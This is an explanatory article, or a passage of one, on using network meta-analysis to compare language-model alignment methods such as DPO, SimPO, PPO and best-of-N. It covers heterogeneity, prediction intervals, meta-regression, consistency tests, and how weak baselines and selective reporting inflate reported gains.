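I² measures the share of the variation in study results that comes from differences in true effects, not the size of those differences. It is roughly τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the standard error of a typical study, so it depends on precision. With τ = 0.15, I² is 50% if the standard errors are 0.15 and 90% if they are 0.05. Testing on more prompts would raise I² even if the methods' true effects varied as much as before.

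I² is also unreliable in small meta-analyses. *Estimates of heterogeneity (I2) can be biased in small meta-analyses* (2014) found that it averages about 12% in meta-analyses of seven studies with no real variation between them. For alignment, τ is more useful to report because it is on the same scale as the effects.

### The effect in a new setting

A confidence interval describes the average effect across studies. A developer wants to know the effect on one particular model with one dataset, which may be well above or below that average. A prediction interval covers this by adding the variance between studies:

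estimate ± 1.96·√(SE² + τ²)

For best-of-16 over DPO, the square root is √(0.253² + 0.15²) = 0.294, so the interval runs from −0.55 to 0.60, or from 0.58 to 1.8 in odds ratios.

Ades and colleagues illustrate this with trials of magnesium after a heart attack. A 1993 meta-analysis found that magnesium helped patients, but a very large later trial, ISIS-4, did not. Experts called the earlier result misleading. But the earlier trials had a τ of 0.58 in log odds, so true effects could easily be three times higher or lower than the typical one. Although ISIS-4's result differed significantly from the average effect, it fell inside the prediction interval, so calculating that interval in 1993 would have shown that such a result was possible.

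Using 1.96 in the formula assumes that τ is known, so the interval is too narrow when τ is estimated from only a few studies. The usual correction for an ordinary meta-analysis of K studies replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, which is undefined for two studies. The natural extension to a network uses one less than the degrees of freedom of Q. In the example, that leaves one degree of freedom, so the multiplier becomes 12.7. The prediction interval for best-of-16 over DPO would then run from −3.7 to 3.8, which covers nearly any result a study could produce.

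Even the corrected intervals are often too narrow. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) simulated meta-analyses with 4 to 20 studies and found that standard 95% intervals contained the new effect substantially less than 95% of the time, particularly with five studies. The paper's alternative draws a plausible τ² from a distribution based on Q, then an average effect given that τ², then a new study's effect, and repeats this thousands of times. Its coverage was generally at least as good as the best existing method's, with slightly wider intervals. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) also accounts for uncertainty in τ, and reports that its intervals typically reach 95% coverage with more than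 three studies. Both methods are for a single comparison, so a network analyst could use them only for pairs of alignment methods that several studies compare directly.

### How little two studies reveal

The estimate of 0.15 for τ is based only on the difference between the two DPO studies' results. A standard 95% confidence interval for τ contains every value that would make this difference unsurprising, and here it runs from 0 to 6.8. If τ were 6.8, the odds ratios from two studies of the same comparison could differ by a factor of several thousand.

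Real pairs of studies can also give very imprecise estimates of τ. *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"* (Röver and Friede, 2023) examined pairs of trials planned together with almost identical protocols. In one pair, which tested an antibiotic for a lung disease, the estimate of τ for one dosing schedule was 0.13, with an interval from 0 to 6.98.

An estimate of zero is no proof that studies agree. If two studies have equal standard errors σ, Röver and Friede's formula for the probability that the estimate of τ is zero is

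P(χ² ≤ σ²/(σ² + τ²))

where χ² has one degree of freedom. If the true τ equals σ, as in the example, the probability is 52%. The usual significance test would also miss the variation 83% of the time. An analyst who switches to a common-effect model whenever this test is not significant will therefore often remove variation that is really there.

The uncertainty about τ carries over to the effect itself. These are four 95% intervals for DPO over SFT based on the same two studies, all centred on 0.65:

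| Approach | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Common effect | 0.44 to 0.86 |
| Edgington's method | 0.38 to 0.92 |
| Random effects, treating τ = 0.15 as known | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| Random effects with the Hartung-Knapp correction | −1.26 to 2.56 |

With two studies, the Hartung-Knapp correction uses a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, so its interval is very wide even though both studies clearly favour DPO. Edgington's method combines the studies' p-values without estimating τ. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (Pawel, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,226 two-study meta-analyses from a German health agency. The method's intervals widened when the two results disagreed but remained informative. However, it provides no τ to use elsewhere in a network. It also assumes a common effect, so its coverage isn't guaranteed when true effects vary.

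### Borrowing information about τ

A Bayesian analysis can use a prior for τ to rule out absurd values. A common choice for log odds ratios is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.5, which has a median of 0.34 and puts 95% of its probability below 0.98. Updating this prior with the two DPO studies gives a median of 0.26 and an interval from 0 to 0.81. This interval is far more useful than 0 to 6.8, but most of the information comes from the prior.

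Medical researchers can base the prior on past data. *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* (Turner, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) used 14,886 meta-analyses to derive priors for different kinds of outcome and treatment. *Two new methods to fit models for network meta-analysis* applies one of these priors to deaths in trials of non-drug treatments. That prior has a median τ² of 0.03 (τ = 0.17) and an upper limit of 0.36 (τ = 0.60).

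Alignment seems to have no such collection, and the medical priors may be too narrow for it. DPO's effects in Meng and colleagues' two Llama settings differ by 0.56, which by itself would suggest a τ of about 0.4. The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 allows for values of that size, so it is a reasonable starting point. The analyst should repeat the analysis with scales of 0.25 and 1 and report any conclusion that changes.

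The other way to learn about τ is to pool several comparisons. Thirteen of Röver and Friede's pairs reported outcomes on a logarithmic scale. Fitting a single τ to these thirteen gave a median of 0.05 and an interval from 0 to 0.13, compared with 0 to 6.98 for the antibiotic pair alone. The low value may partly reflect selection, because all the pairs had appeared together in one leading journal, which might have been less likely if their results had disagreed. Alignment researchers could similarly pool the many published comparisons of DPO with SFT to estimate a τ for use in sparser parts of a network.

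### Second-order sampling error

Variation between studies can mislead even when each study is so large that its own sampling error is negligible. The studies' settings are a sample of many possible settings, and a small sample can be unrepresentative. Ades and colleagues call this second-order sampling error.

Their example of two equally effective drugs also applies to DPO and SimPO if some unrecorded quality of the preference data raises both methods' effects over SFT from 1 to 2 in half of all studies. A single perfect study of DPO gives an effect of either 1 or 2, so it always misses the average of 1.5 by 0.5. With two studies, half the time one gives 1 and the other gives 2, and their mean is exactly 1.5. The other half of the time both give the same effect and their mean misses by 0.5, so the expected error is 0.25.

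An indirect comparison of SimPO with DPO through SFT is biased whenever a study characteristic that changes either method's effect relative to SFT is more common in one set of studies (SimPO against SFT) than in the other (DPO against SFT).

| Studies of each comparison with SFT | Expected error, DPO over SFT | Expected error, SimPO over DPO through SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
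| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

With two or more studies per comparison, the indirect comparison has the larger error, despite using twice as many studies. The method isn't biased, because its error would still average zero over many possible networks. But a developer has only one network, usually with one or two studies for each comparison. Adding more settings reduces this kind of error, as does finding the feature that causes the variation and including it in the model, but using larger benchmarks doesn't.

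### Network meta-regression

Network meta-regression lets effects depend on a recorded feature of the study. For model size, a convenient variable is xᵢ = ln(size/8 billion), which is zero for an 8-billion-parameter model. The equation becomes

yᵢ = d(B) − d(A) + [β(B) − β(A)]·xᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ

with β(SFT) = 0. The basic effects d now apply to an 8-billion-parameter model, and doubling the model's size changes DPO's effect over SFT by β(DPO)·ln 2.

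The analyst can estimate a separate slope for every method, assume the slopes come from a common distribution, or use one slope for all methods except SFT. A single slope needs the least data, but it cancels out of comparisons between two methods other than SFT. It therefore can't represent a change like the one in Li's experiments, where SimPO overtook DPO as models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

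A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the relationship between model size and effect. A line through Li's results for SimPO over SFT at those two sizes predicts an effect of −0.07 at 3 billion parameters, whereas the scores there give −1.11. Formatting problems affected the 3-billion-parameter scores, but an analyst with studies at only two sizes would have had no warning of those problems or of the line's poor fit.

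Thom and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that estimating one slope takes about ten studies with a good spread of values. A model with separate slopes for four methods has six parameters, not counting τ, which is more than the five studies in the invented network can support. Only one of those studies tests best-of-16, so its slope can't be estimated.

Kwarteng and colleagues simulated 120 kinds of network to see what happens when the model is wrong. Each network had seven treatments and started with four studies for every pair, and the researchers then removed some comparisons. Leaving out a real effect modifier reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to below 86% in most settings. Assuming one slope when treatments had different slopes gave coverage below 88%. Separate slopes worked well in dense networks but less reliably in sparse ones with a large τ.

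Statistical models that left out the modifier did worse partly because of how the simulation was designed. The modifier averaged 2 across studies, but the models were scored on their estimates of the effect when the modifier was 0. A developer who applies results from small AI models to a much larger one faces a similar mismatch. Leaving out the modifier would matter less for a developer whose AI model is typical of the published studies.

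Alignment studies differ in many features at once, and few networks will have enough studies for a regression on all of them. In *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026) used a language model to identify which studies were most alike, then sorted 58 studies of premature birth and IQ into three groups. τ² was 0.11 overall and 0.06, 0.15 and 0.11 within the groups. One group was more uniform, but the simple average of the three values is also 0.11, so the grouping explained little of the variation. Grouping studies this way may be useful for suggesting features to examine, but not as a replacement for recording them.

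### Class effects for families of methods

New variants of DPO often have only one or two studies. A class-effect model assumes that the members of a family have similar effects:

d(k) = D + vₖ

where D is the average effect of the family over SFT and vₖ is normally distributed with standard deviation ω. Setting ω to zero merges the variants into one node, and a very large ω treats them as unrelated.

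Suppose the average for preference optimization is 0.70, ω is 0.15, and a new variant's only study reports an effect of 1.20 with a standard error of 0.30. The variant's own result gets a weight of 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.30²) = 0.20, so the model's estimate is 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.80. This correction helps if the high score was luck, but it also pulls down a variant that really is better. Estimating ω requires several variants with reasonably precise results, just as estimating τ requires several studies. The estimate also depends on how the family is defined, which the analyst should decide before seeing the results. For example, online DPO may belong with PPO and GRPO rather than with offline DPO.

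### Component models for combinations

Component models suit methods built from separable parts. In the simplest version, the effects of the parts add:

d(DPO + best-of-16) = c(DPO) + c(best-of-16)

With the random-effects estimates from the example, DPO plus best-of-16 would have an effect of 0.673 + 0.700 = 1.37 over SFT. If SFT scores 20%, the combination should score about 50%.

This is probably too optimistic, because best-of-16 may well add less to a DPO model than to an SFT model. An interaction term can correct the sum, but estimating it requires at least one study that includes the combination, such as a comparison of DPO plus best-of-16 with DPO alone.

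The same approach can divide SimPO's effect among the features that distinguish its loss from DPO's:

d(SimPO) = c(DPO) + c(no reference) + c(length averaging) + c(margin)

If every study changes all three features together, the model can estimate only the sum of their effects. Separating the effects requires ablation studies, in which researchers remove one feature at a time. Many alignment papers already include ablations of their own method.

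A component model can also join parts of a network that have no method in common, if they share a component. But the link then depends on the assumption that component effects add. *Model selection for component network meta-analysis in connected and disconnected networks* (2022) simulated mild and strong violations of that assumption. Choosing interaction terms from the data did not work well in disconnected networks, and the paper recommends analysing each part separately.

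### Dose-response models for N

Separate nodes for best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 ignore the fact that they are doses of one method. A dose-response model replaces them with a curve. One candidate borrows the shape that Gao and colleagues found for reward scores:

d(N) = b₁·√KL − b₂·KL, where KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 1, the KL and the effect are both zero because best-of-1 is ordinary sampling. The curve can rise and then fall as N increases.

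Suppose best-of-4 has an effect of 0.50 and best-of-16 an effect of 0.70. The two equations give b₁ = 0.78 and b₂ = 0.20. The model predicts an effect of 0.77 for best-of-64 and puts the best N at about 140. But if the effect of best-of-4 were 0.45, a change much smaller than a typical standard error, the best N would be over 2 million. Two doses are enough to fit this curve, but finding its peak requires at least three values of N, including some large enough for the score to fall.

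Studies also use different reward models, which change the curve. *A dose-effect network meta-analysis model* (2021), which covers 21 antidepressants and placebo, offers several ways to share information between curves. The coefficients can be the same for all drugs, drawn from a common distribution, or similar only within a class of drugs. For best-of-N, a class could be reward models of similar size and training data.

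### Effects across studies and effects within them

A regression on study averages can suggest the wrong explanation for why effects differ. Suppose one study has 20% coding prompts and finds a DPO effect of 0.4, while a second has 80% coding prompts and finds an effect of 1.0. A line through these two points puts DPO's effect at 1.2 on coding prompts and 0.2 on other prompts. But DPO may help equally on both kinds, and the second study may have found a larger effect because it used better preference data. The mix of prompts was not randomly assigned to studies, so it can be confounded with anything else that differs between them.

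Results for individual prompts avoid this problem. Within one study, coding and other prompts share the same trained models, data and judge, so if DPO's effect differs between the two kinds of prompt, differences in preference data between studies can't be the cause.

Averaging success rates over prompts of varying difficulty also shrinks a method's measured effect in log odds. Suppose a method raises the log odds of success by exactly 1 on every prompt. Half the prompts are easy, with baseline log odds of 2, and half are hard, with log odds of −2. The average success rate rises from 50% to 61%, an increase of only 0.45 in log odds. A benchmark on which all prompts were equally difficult would show the full effect of 1. Two studies could therefore report different effects for a method that works identically in both.

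Multi-level network meta-regression handles both problems by modelling individual prompts. For method k in study i, on a prompt with feature x, the log odds of success are

ln[p/(1 − p)] = μᵢ + d(k) + [γ + β(k)]·x

where μᵢ is the study's baseline, γ is the feature's effect on every method's score, and β(k) is the extra change for method k. If a study reports only an overall score, the model calculates p for each value of x and averages these probabilities over the study's prompts. It can then compare the result with the published score. According to Ades and colleagues, this gives the same answer as an ordinary network meta-analysis if every study reports only averages, and the same as a full individual-level regression if every study releases its data. It can also predict the methods' effects for any specified population, such as the mix of prompts that a developer's users send.

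The prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K are public, so anyone can measure their features exactly, whereas medical analysts often have to reconstruct the mix of patients in a competitor's trial from a few summary statistics. The analyst still needs per-prompt results from at least some studies, ideally covering every method. The analyst also needs to add a term for each prompt to the model, because every method answers the same prompts.

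Per-prompt data can't show how model size changes an effect, because each training run uses the same model for every prompt. Only studies that train models of several sizes under one protocol, as Li did, provide within-study evidence of this.

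## Testing whether direct and indirect evidence agree

Studies that compare PPO with DPO directly may find a different effect from the one implied by studies that compare each method with SFT. Consistency means that the true direct and indirect effects are equal. Analysts judge transitivity from the features of the studies, but they can test consistency on the results if at least one comparison has both direct and indirect evidence from separate studies.

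### Where a test is possible

The test needs a closed loop of comparisons, with results from separate studies around the loop. *A Path‐Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta‐Analysis* (Tahmasebi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of independent loops as E − N + 1, where E is the number of pairs with direct evidence and N is the number of treatments. The invented network has four such pairs and four treatments, so it has one loop, which includes SFT, DPO and PPO but not best-of-16.

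Some published networks have no closed loops. *Comparative efficacy of different scoliosis-specific exercise protocols on cobb angle* (2026) analysed five features of exercise programmes in separate networks, three of which had no closed loop. The paper describes testing as "not required" for those three, but they rely on the same assumption as the other two, and nobody can check it without a loop.

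A single multi-arm study can't test whether direct and indirect evidence agree. If SFT, DPO and SimPO have log odds of a, b and c in one study, the indirect difference between SFT and SimPO, (b − a) + (c − b), always equals the direct difference, c − a. The eleven arms in Pang and colleagues' main experiment form 165 triangles, and the two differences match exactly in every one. If a judge compares each pair of methods directly, the differences may not match, but this reflects cyclic preferences in the judge. Meng and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both tested SFT, DPO and SimPO together, so their papers don't provide this test for the best-studied triangle in alignment.

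### The loop test

The loop test compares the direct estimate for one pair with the indirect estimate through the rest of the loop. In the invented network, PPO's effect over DPO is 0.10 directly, with a standard error of 0.20, and 0.25 through SFT, with a standard error of 0.226. The two estimates come from different studies, so their variances add:

difference = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15

SE = √(0.20² + 0.226²) = 0.302

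z = 0.15/0.302 = 0.5

The p-value is 0.62, so the loop passes.

The test gives the same result whichever pair of methods is chosen. DPO beats SFT by 0.65 in the direct comparison and by 0.80 in the indirect comparison through PPO, which again gives a difference of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.302. A failed loop test therefore can't show which comparison caused the disagreement.

The test works well for a single triangle of two-arm studies but is awkward for larger networks. Tahmasebi and colleagues reanalysed a network of ten diabetes treatments with 35 loops. Only six of the loops are independent, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the six. Testing all 35 at the 5% level would give an average of 1.75 false alarms in a network with no inconsistency. Analysts also often leave multi-arm studies out of the test, and doing this for alignment would exclude much of the literature.

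### How little a pass shows

The test has an 80% chance of detecting a true inconsistency of 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Here that is 0.85, about five times the network's estimate of PPO's lead over DPO (0.166). The test would detect an inconsistency of 0.2, which is large enough to change some decisions, only about 10% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 18 times as many studies of every comparison in the loop, even if true effects didn't vary between studies. If τ is 0.15, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.384, and an inconsistency must be at least 1.08 to have an 80% chance of detection.

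The test could even miss a serious copying error. If someone entered study 4 with the wrong sign, the direct estimate would be −0.10 instead of 0.10. The difference would rise to 0.35, but z would be only 1.2.

Chaimani and colleagues therefore advise authors to check whether the confidence interval for the difference includes values large enough to matter. In the example, the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.74, so the results are compatible with both perfect agreement and a disagreement several times larger than the effect.

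### Node-splitting

Node-splitting, also known as side-splitting, compares the direct evidence on one pair of methods with the indirect evidence from the rest of the network. The analyst removes the direct evidence on the pair, refits the model to get the indirect estimate, and tests the difference between the two estimates as before. The analyst can repeat this for every pair that has both kinds of evidence.

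With two-arm studies and a fixed τ, refitting is unnecessary. The network estimate is an average of the direct and indirect estimates, weighted by 1/variance, so the indirect part follows by subtraction:

1/V(indirect) = 1/V(network) − 1/V(direct)

indirect = V(indirect) × [network/V(network) − direct/V(direct)]

For PPO over DPO, the first line gives 44.5 − 25 = 19.5, so the indirect variance is 1/19.5 ≈ 0.051. The second line gives 0.25. The indirect variance and the 0.25 match the loop test because the example has only one loop.

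Node-splitting helps locate a conflict in a network with several loops. Chaimani and colleagues show node-splitting results for a network of four drug treatments and placebo for preventing strokes and other vascular events. None of the seven comparisons they list was significantly inconsistent, and the lowest p-value was 0.28. For that comparison, the direct effect was −0.45 and the indirect effect −0.32. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.39 to 0.11, so the result doesn't rule out a conflict nearly as large as the effect.

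Node-splitting can also miss a conflict between two indirect routes because it pools them. In an invented example by Tahmasebi and colleagues, the direct effect for one pair is 2, one indirect route gives 1 and another gives 3. The pooled indirect effect is 2, so node-splitting finds perfect agreement for that pair. It does detect the conflict when applied to a different pair in the same network.

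Their alternative, a path-based test, keeps the routes separate and tests whether all of them agree. In the diabetes network, metformin's effect on blood sugar relative to placebo was −1.15 directly and −1.06 indirectly, and node-splitting gave a p-value of 0.45. The seven separate routes gave effects from −1.46 to −0.32, and the path-based test gave a p-value of 0.001. That calculation assumed no variation between studies of the same comparison, so part of the apparent conflict may be ordinary variation of that kind. The test also works for pairs with no direct evidence if two independent routes connect them. An analyst could use it for SimPO and best-of-N if separate studies linked them through SFT and also through DPO.

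### The design-by-treatment model

Higgins, Jackson and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, proposed a test for the whole network that handles multi-arm studies properly. They define a study's design as the set of treatments it compares, and let each treatment's effect depend on the design. In the notation of the random-effects model, a study of B against A with design D has the result

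yᵢ = d(B) − d(A) + [w_D(B) − w_D(A)] + uᵢ + εᵢ

where the w terms measure how far effects in that design depart from the reference values d. The analyst has to set some of them to zero, because the data can't determine them all. A chi-squared test then asks whether the remaining w terms are all zero. Their number is

(sum over designs of arms − 1) − (number of treatments − 1)

Higgins and colleagues applied the model to 24 trials of four ways to help people quit smoking. The trials had eight designs, six with two arms and two with three, so there were 10 − 3 = 7 terms to test. The chi-squared statistic was 5.11, with a p-value of 0.65.

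An older model by Lu and Ades allows inconsistency only around loops. In a network with multi-arm studies, its results depend on the order in which the analyst lists the treatments. For the smoking trials, different orders gave p-values from 0.27 to 0.90. The design-by-treatment model avoids this arbitrary choice but has more parameters and therefore less power. It also tests the whole network at once, so an analyst who gets a low p-value still needs node-splitting or the individual w terms to find the source of the inconsistency.

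Both methods are available in netmeta:

```r
netsplit(fit)        # node-splitting, pair by pair
decomp.design(fit)   # design-by-treatment test
```

In the invented network, the second function splits the total Q of 2.25 into 2.0 within designs, which comes from the two DPO studies, and 0.25 between designs. The between-design value equals the square of the loop test's z.

This model is difficult to apply to alignment papers because most introduce a new method and therefore have a design that no other paper shares. Suppose five papers each test SFT, DPO, SimPO and one new method, different in each paper. The formula gives 15 − 7 = 8 inconsistency terms, and no design has a second study from which to estimate τ. If the analyst leaves out the five new methods, all five papers have the same design, so there are no inconsistency terms. The same disagreement between the papers, still with eight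 degrees of freedom, is then classified as heterogeneity.

*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* notes that different ways of merging designs usually give similar results because multi-arm trials are few. The same can't be assumed in alignment, where multi-arm studies are the norm. A sensible rule is to define designs by the methods that appear in at least two studies, because a method that appears in only one study adds no information about how the others compare.

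### How often medical networks fail

*Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2011) examined 112 independent triangles of medical evidence, mostly from Cochrane reviews, with a total of 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients. Each triangle compared two treatments directly in one set of trials and indirectly through two other sets. The direct and indirect estimates differed significantly in 16 triangles, or 14% (95% confidence interval 9% to 22%), compared with about 5% expected by chance alone.

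When Song and colleagues added indirect evidence to the direct comparisons, 14 of the 39 statistically significant results were no longer significant. Only 3 of the 73 non-significant results became significant.

Studies of whole networks support the same conclusion. In a 2013 study of 40 networks, Veroniki and others found inconsistency in about one in ten loops and one in eight networks. Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues applied the design-by-treatment test to 201 published networks, with a median of 20 studies each, in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics* (2021). The test was significant at the 5% level in 28 networks (14%) and at the 10% level in 39. In 186 networks (92%), at least one comparison was based on a single study.

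Veroniki and colleagues estimate that 12% to 20% of networks are truly inconsistent. If π is that share, the proportion that fail the test should be

0.14 = 0.05 × (1 − π) + power × π

Their range assumes a power of 50% to 80%, which looks high given the paper's own warnings that these tests are weak. With a power of 30%, π would be 36%, and with 20%, 60%. The failure rate shows that inconsistency is more common than chance would explain, but it is a poor guide to how common it is.

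Ades and colleagues argue that these collections come from a period when reviewers freely pooled different doses and patient groups, so narrower analyses made for a specific decision may fail consistency tests less often. They call for studying the two kinds of analysis separately.

### Whether the rates carry over to alignment

Nobody appears to have measured how often alignment networks fail these tests. In Song and colleagues' data, 28% of triangles with subjective outcomes were inconsistent, compared with 10% of those with objective ones. A win rate scored by a judge resembles a subjective outcome, which suggests that networks built on chat benchmarks would be inconsistent more often than those built on maths benchmarks. But this was one of nine subgroup comparisons, and only 29 triangles had subjective outcomes. The cause of the inconsistency may also differ. Knowing which treatment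 was given can affect doctors' and patients' ratings, whereas a language model judge normally sees unlabelled responses and is biased by their length and style instead.

More worryingly, 31% of triangles with three to five trials were inconsistent, compared with none of the 34 that had 15 or more. Triangles with more trials have more power to detect a conflict, so one would expect the opposite pattern. Song and colleagues suspect that small trials are more prone to selective publication. When true effects vary across studies, direct and indirect estimates can also disagree through second-order sampling error alone if each comparison has only a few studies, as most alignment comparisons would.

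Li's maths results show that a loop can be highly inconsistent even when no judge is involved. Linking comparisons at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gave an indirect effect of −0.06 for SimPO over SFT, while the direct effect at 7 billion is 0.62. If a separate study had supplied that direct comparison and all the arms were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.17 and z would be about 4. The benchmark's 1,319 problems make each result precise enough for the test to detect an effect modifier this strong.

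However, the result depends on which model the added study used. If SimPO and SFT had been about equal on that model, the direct and indirect estimates would have agreed, but the indirect estimate would still have been wrong at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The consistency test compares averages over the studies in the network, so passing it doesn't establish that the estimate holds for any particular model.

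Analysts also cannot rely on prior judgement alone. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate* that ratings of how similar trials were did not predict the gap between direct and indirect estimates well enough.

### What to do after a failure

The first step is to recheck the extracted data for every study in the loop. In alignment studies, the most likely errors are a reversed sign, a baseline copied from another paper, or a mixture of strict and flexible scoring.

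If the data are right, the next possible cause to check is an effect modifier that is unevenly distributed around the loop, such as model size or the source of the preference data. Removing one study at a time helps narrow the search. *Network meta-analysis of the efficacy of different exercise therapies* (2026), on knee osteoarthritis, found one inconsistent loop in its muscle strength results, which became consistent when a single study was removed. That study had combined yoga with gait training and lasted only four weeks. The paper rightly notes that this identifies an influential study but doesn't prove why it differed. In a small network, removing almost any study also widens the interval, which by itself can turn a failed consistency test into a passed one.

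Sometimes one label covers two methods. If the studies comparing DPO with SFT used offline DPO and the study comparing PPO with DPO used online DPO, the analyst should split the DPO node. In the invented network, this would leave five methods and four comparisons, so no loop would remain. Because splitting a node can remove a conflict by making it untestable, the analyst should do it only when the studies' methods sections show a real difference.

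If the analyst cannot explain the disagreement, they can fit a model that allows inconsistency. Higgins and colleagues prefer fixed w terms. In the example, these would give an estimate for PPO over DPO of 0.10 from one design and 0.25 from the others, with no guidance on which to use. Other models draw the inconsistency terms from a common random distribution, which gives a single estimate, usually with a wider interval. Ades and colleagues found only two methodological papers that compared such models with ordinary ones. The estimates differed by at most a fraction of the variation between studies, and the treatment rankings did not change. Ades and colleagues also note that in some networks only one or two comparisons conflict, and a common distribution describes this poorly.

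An ordinary random-effects model may count some of the conflict between direct and indirect evidence as heterogeneity (τ). In the networks where Veroniki and colleagues found evidence of inconsistency, τ was larger under a consistency model than under an inconsistency model. A sharp fall in τ after adding the inconsistency terms is therefore itself a warning of conflict.

The last option is to report the direct and indirect estimates separately, without combining them. Donegan, Williamson and colleagues (2010), in *Indirect Comparisons*, found two reviews that had done this after detecting inconsistency, and considered their approach entirely reasonable. Higgins and colleagues list several remedies but say the best strategy remains unclear. For alignment, an unexplained conflict between the estimates is a good reason not to combine them if it is large enough to change the choice of method.

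### Is direct evidence better?

Many guides advise analysts to prefer direct evidence and to use indirect evidence only to fill gaps. Song and colleagues' results give this advice some support, since they found more conflict between the two than chance would produce and urged caution about drawing firm conclusions from indirect evidence alone. But a conflict doesn't show which evidence is wrong, and according to Donegan and colleagues, indirect evidence is sometimes less biased than direct evidence. Earlier studies had found that new drugs looked better in direct comparisons than in indirect ones, perhaps because of optimism about the new treatment. Song and colleagues looked for this pattern in 65 of their triangles and found no significant difference.

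Ades and colleagues reply that the advice has no theoretical basis. An indirect estimate is a sum of direct ones, so it is unbiased if they are. In a large network, studies also can't be sorted into direct and indirect, because a study comparing DPO with SFT is direct evidence for that pair and indirect evidence for several others. They add that choosing the more trusted source separately for each pair can produce an impossible set of results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

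The algebra is correct, but it assumes that all the estimates being combined are unbiased for the same population. Linking Li's two model sizes violated that assumption. A direct study avoids this problem because both of its arms use the same model. If a developer's model is different, however, the direct study can still mislead, and an indirect estimate from studies of more similar models may be a better guide.

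Relevance to the developer's setting and freedom from bias should therefore matter more than whether the evidence is direct. The weights in the network model already account for the lower precision of indirect estimates, so discounting them further needs a specific reason, such as a known difference in effect modifiers. There is no such reason in the invented network, so using only study 4 to compare PPO with DPO would discard three relevant studies.

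## Correcting for weak baselines and selective reporting

Most comparisons of alignment methods appear in papers that introduce one of the methods, so the authors usually have a reason to favour that method. A random-effects model does little to correct for this bias, because it assumes that studies overstate an effect about as often as they understate it.

### How a gain becomes too large

Authors often tune their own method more than the baseline. Suppose the two are equally good, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.09 in log odds, the larger of Li's two figures for DPO. If the authors train the new method 20 times with slightly different settings and report the best result, they can expect it to be 1.87 standard deviations above average. Compared with a baseline trained once, the new method then appears to lead by 0.17, about as much as SimPO's reported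 lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct. Retraining the best configuration with new seeds would remove the gain from luck but not the advantage of a longer search, which can be larger still, given how much DPO's results varied with its hyperparameters in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments.

Authors also choose which methods to compare with their own, and they may leave out a strong one or run a weak version of it. Ritzert's graph-learning results suggest that even a simple baseline can beat newer methods when researchers run it well.

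Selective reporting also inflates a method's apparent lead. If authors test a method with no real advantage on ten benchmarks, each with an independent standard error of 0.10, and report only the five best results, the average reported lead is 0.07. Leaving failures unpublished adds to this bias. Suppose 100 teams each invent a variant exactly as good as DPO, test it with a standard error of 0.10, and publish only if it leads by at least 0.16. About five papers will appear, with an average lead of 0.20. The unpublished results may look more like Li's, where none of 20 variants was significantly better than standard DPO.

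### A baseline weakened by software bugs

A recent case comes from training models to solve maths problems. The standard method is SFT on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Several teams proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two stages, and reported better results. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the improvement to two bugs in the software used for the SFT baselines.

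Training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller parts to save memory, then adds up their gradients before updating the model. One bug made the DeepSpeed library use only the gradients from the first part in one common configuration. The other, in the OpenRLHF package, gave each part equal weight regardless of its length. If one part has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 900 with an average loss of 2, the correct average is 1.9, but OpenRLHF would compute 1.5. The mixed-policy methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so it weakened only the baselines they were compared with.

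Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT on the earlier papers' dataset of about 46,000 problems, using three seeds per software version. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 49.1 when they fixed only the OpenRLHF bug, to 53.4 when they fixed only the DeepSpeed bug, and to 54.0 when they fixed both. A separate implementation gave 53.8. The 5.7-point gain from fixing both bugs is about 0.23 in log odds, as large as many differences between alignment methods.

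With reinforcement learning added, the repaired recipe averaged 57.0 on a slightly different set of six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed-policy method, SRFT. SRFT's SFT baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT, it scored 7.6 points below SRFT with SRFT's settings but only 2.1 points below with the other teams' settings. The team behind another method, Prefix-RFT, had copied its SFT scores from an earlier paper, so the same faulty baseline exaggerated the gains of two methods.

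The re-evaluation has a similar weakness. Limozin and colleagues took SRFT's score from its paper, so the 3.8-point lead compares results from different laboratories. They retrained only two of the five mixed-policy methods, with one seed each, and one of these, LUFFY, scored 46.3 instead of the published 50.1. The repaired SFT model still beat LUFFY's published score without any reinforcement learning. On three tests outside maths, SRFT still led by 62.5 to 59.9. Nobody in these papers tried mixed-policy training on top of a working SFT model, so that combination may still improve results.

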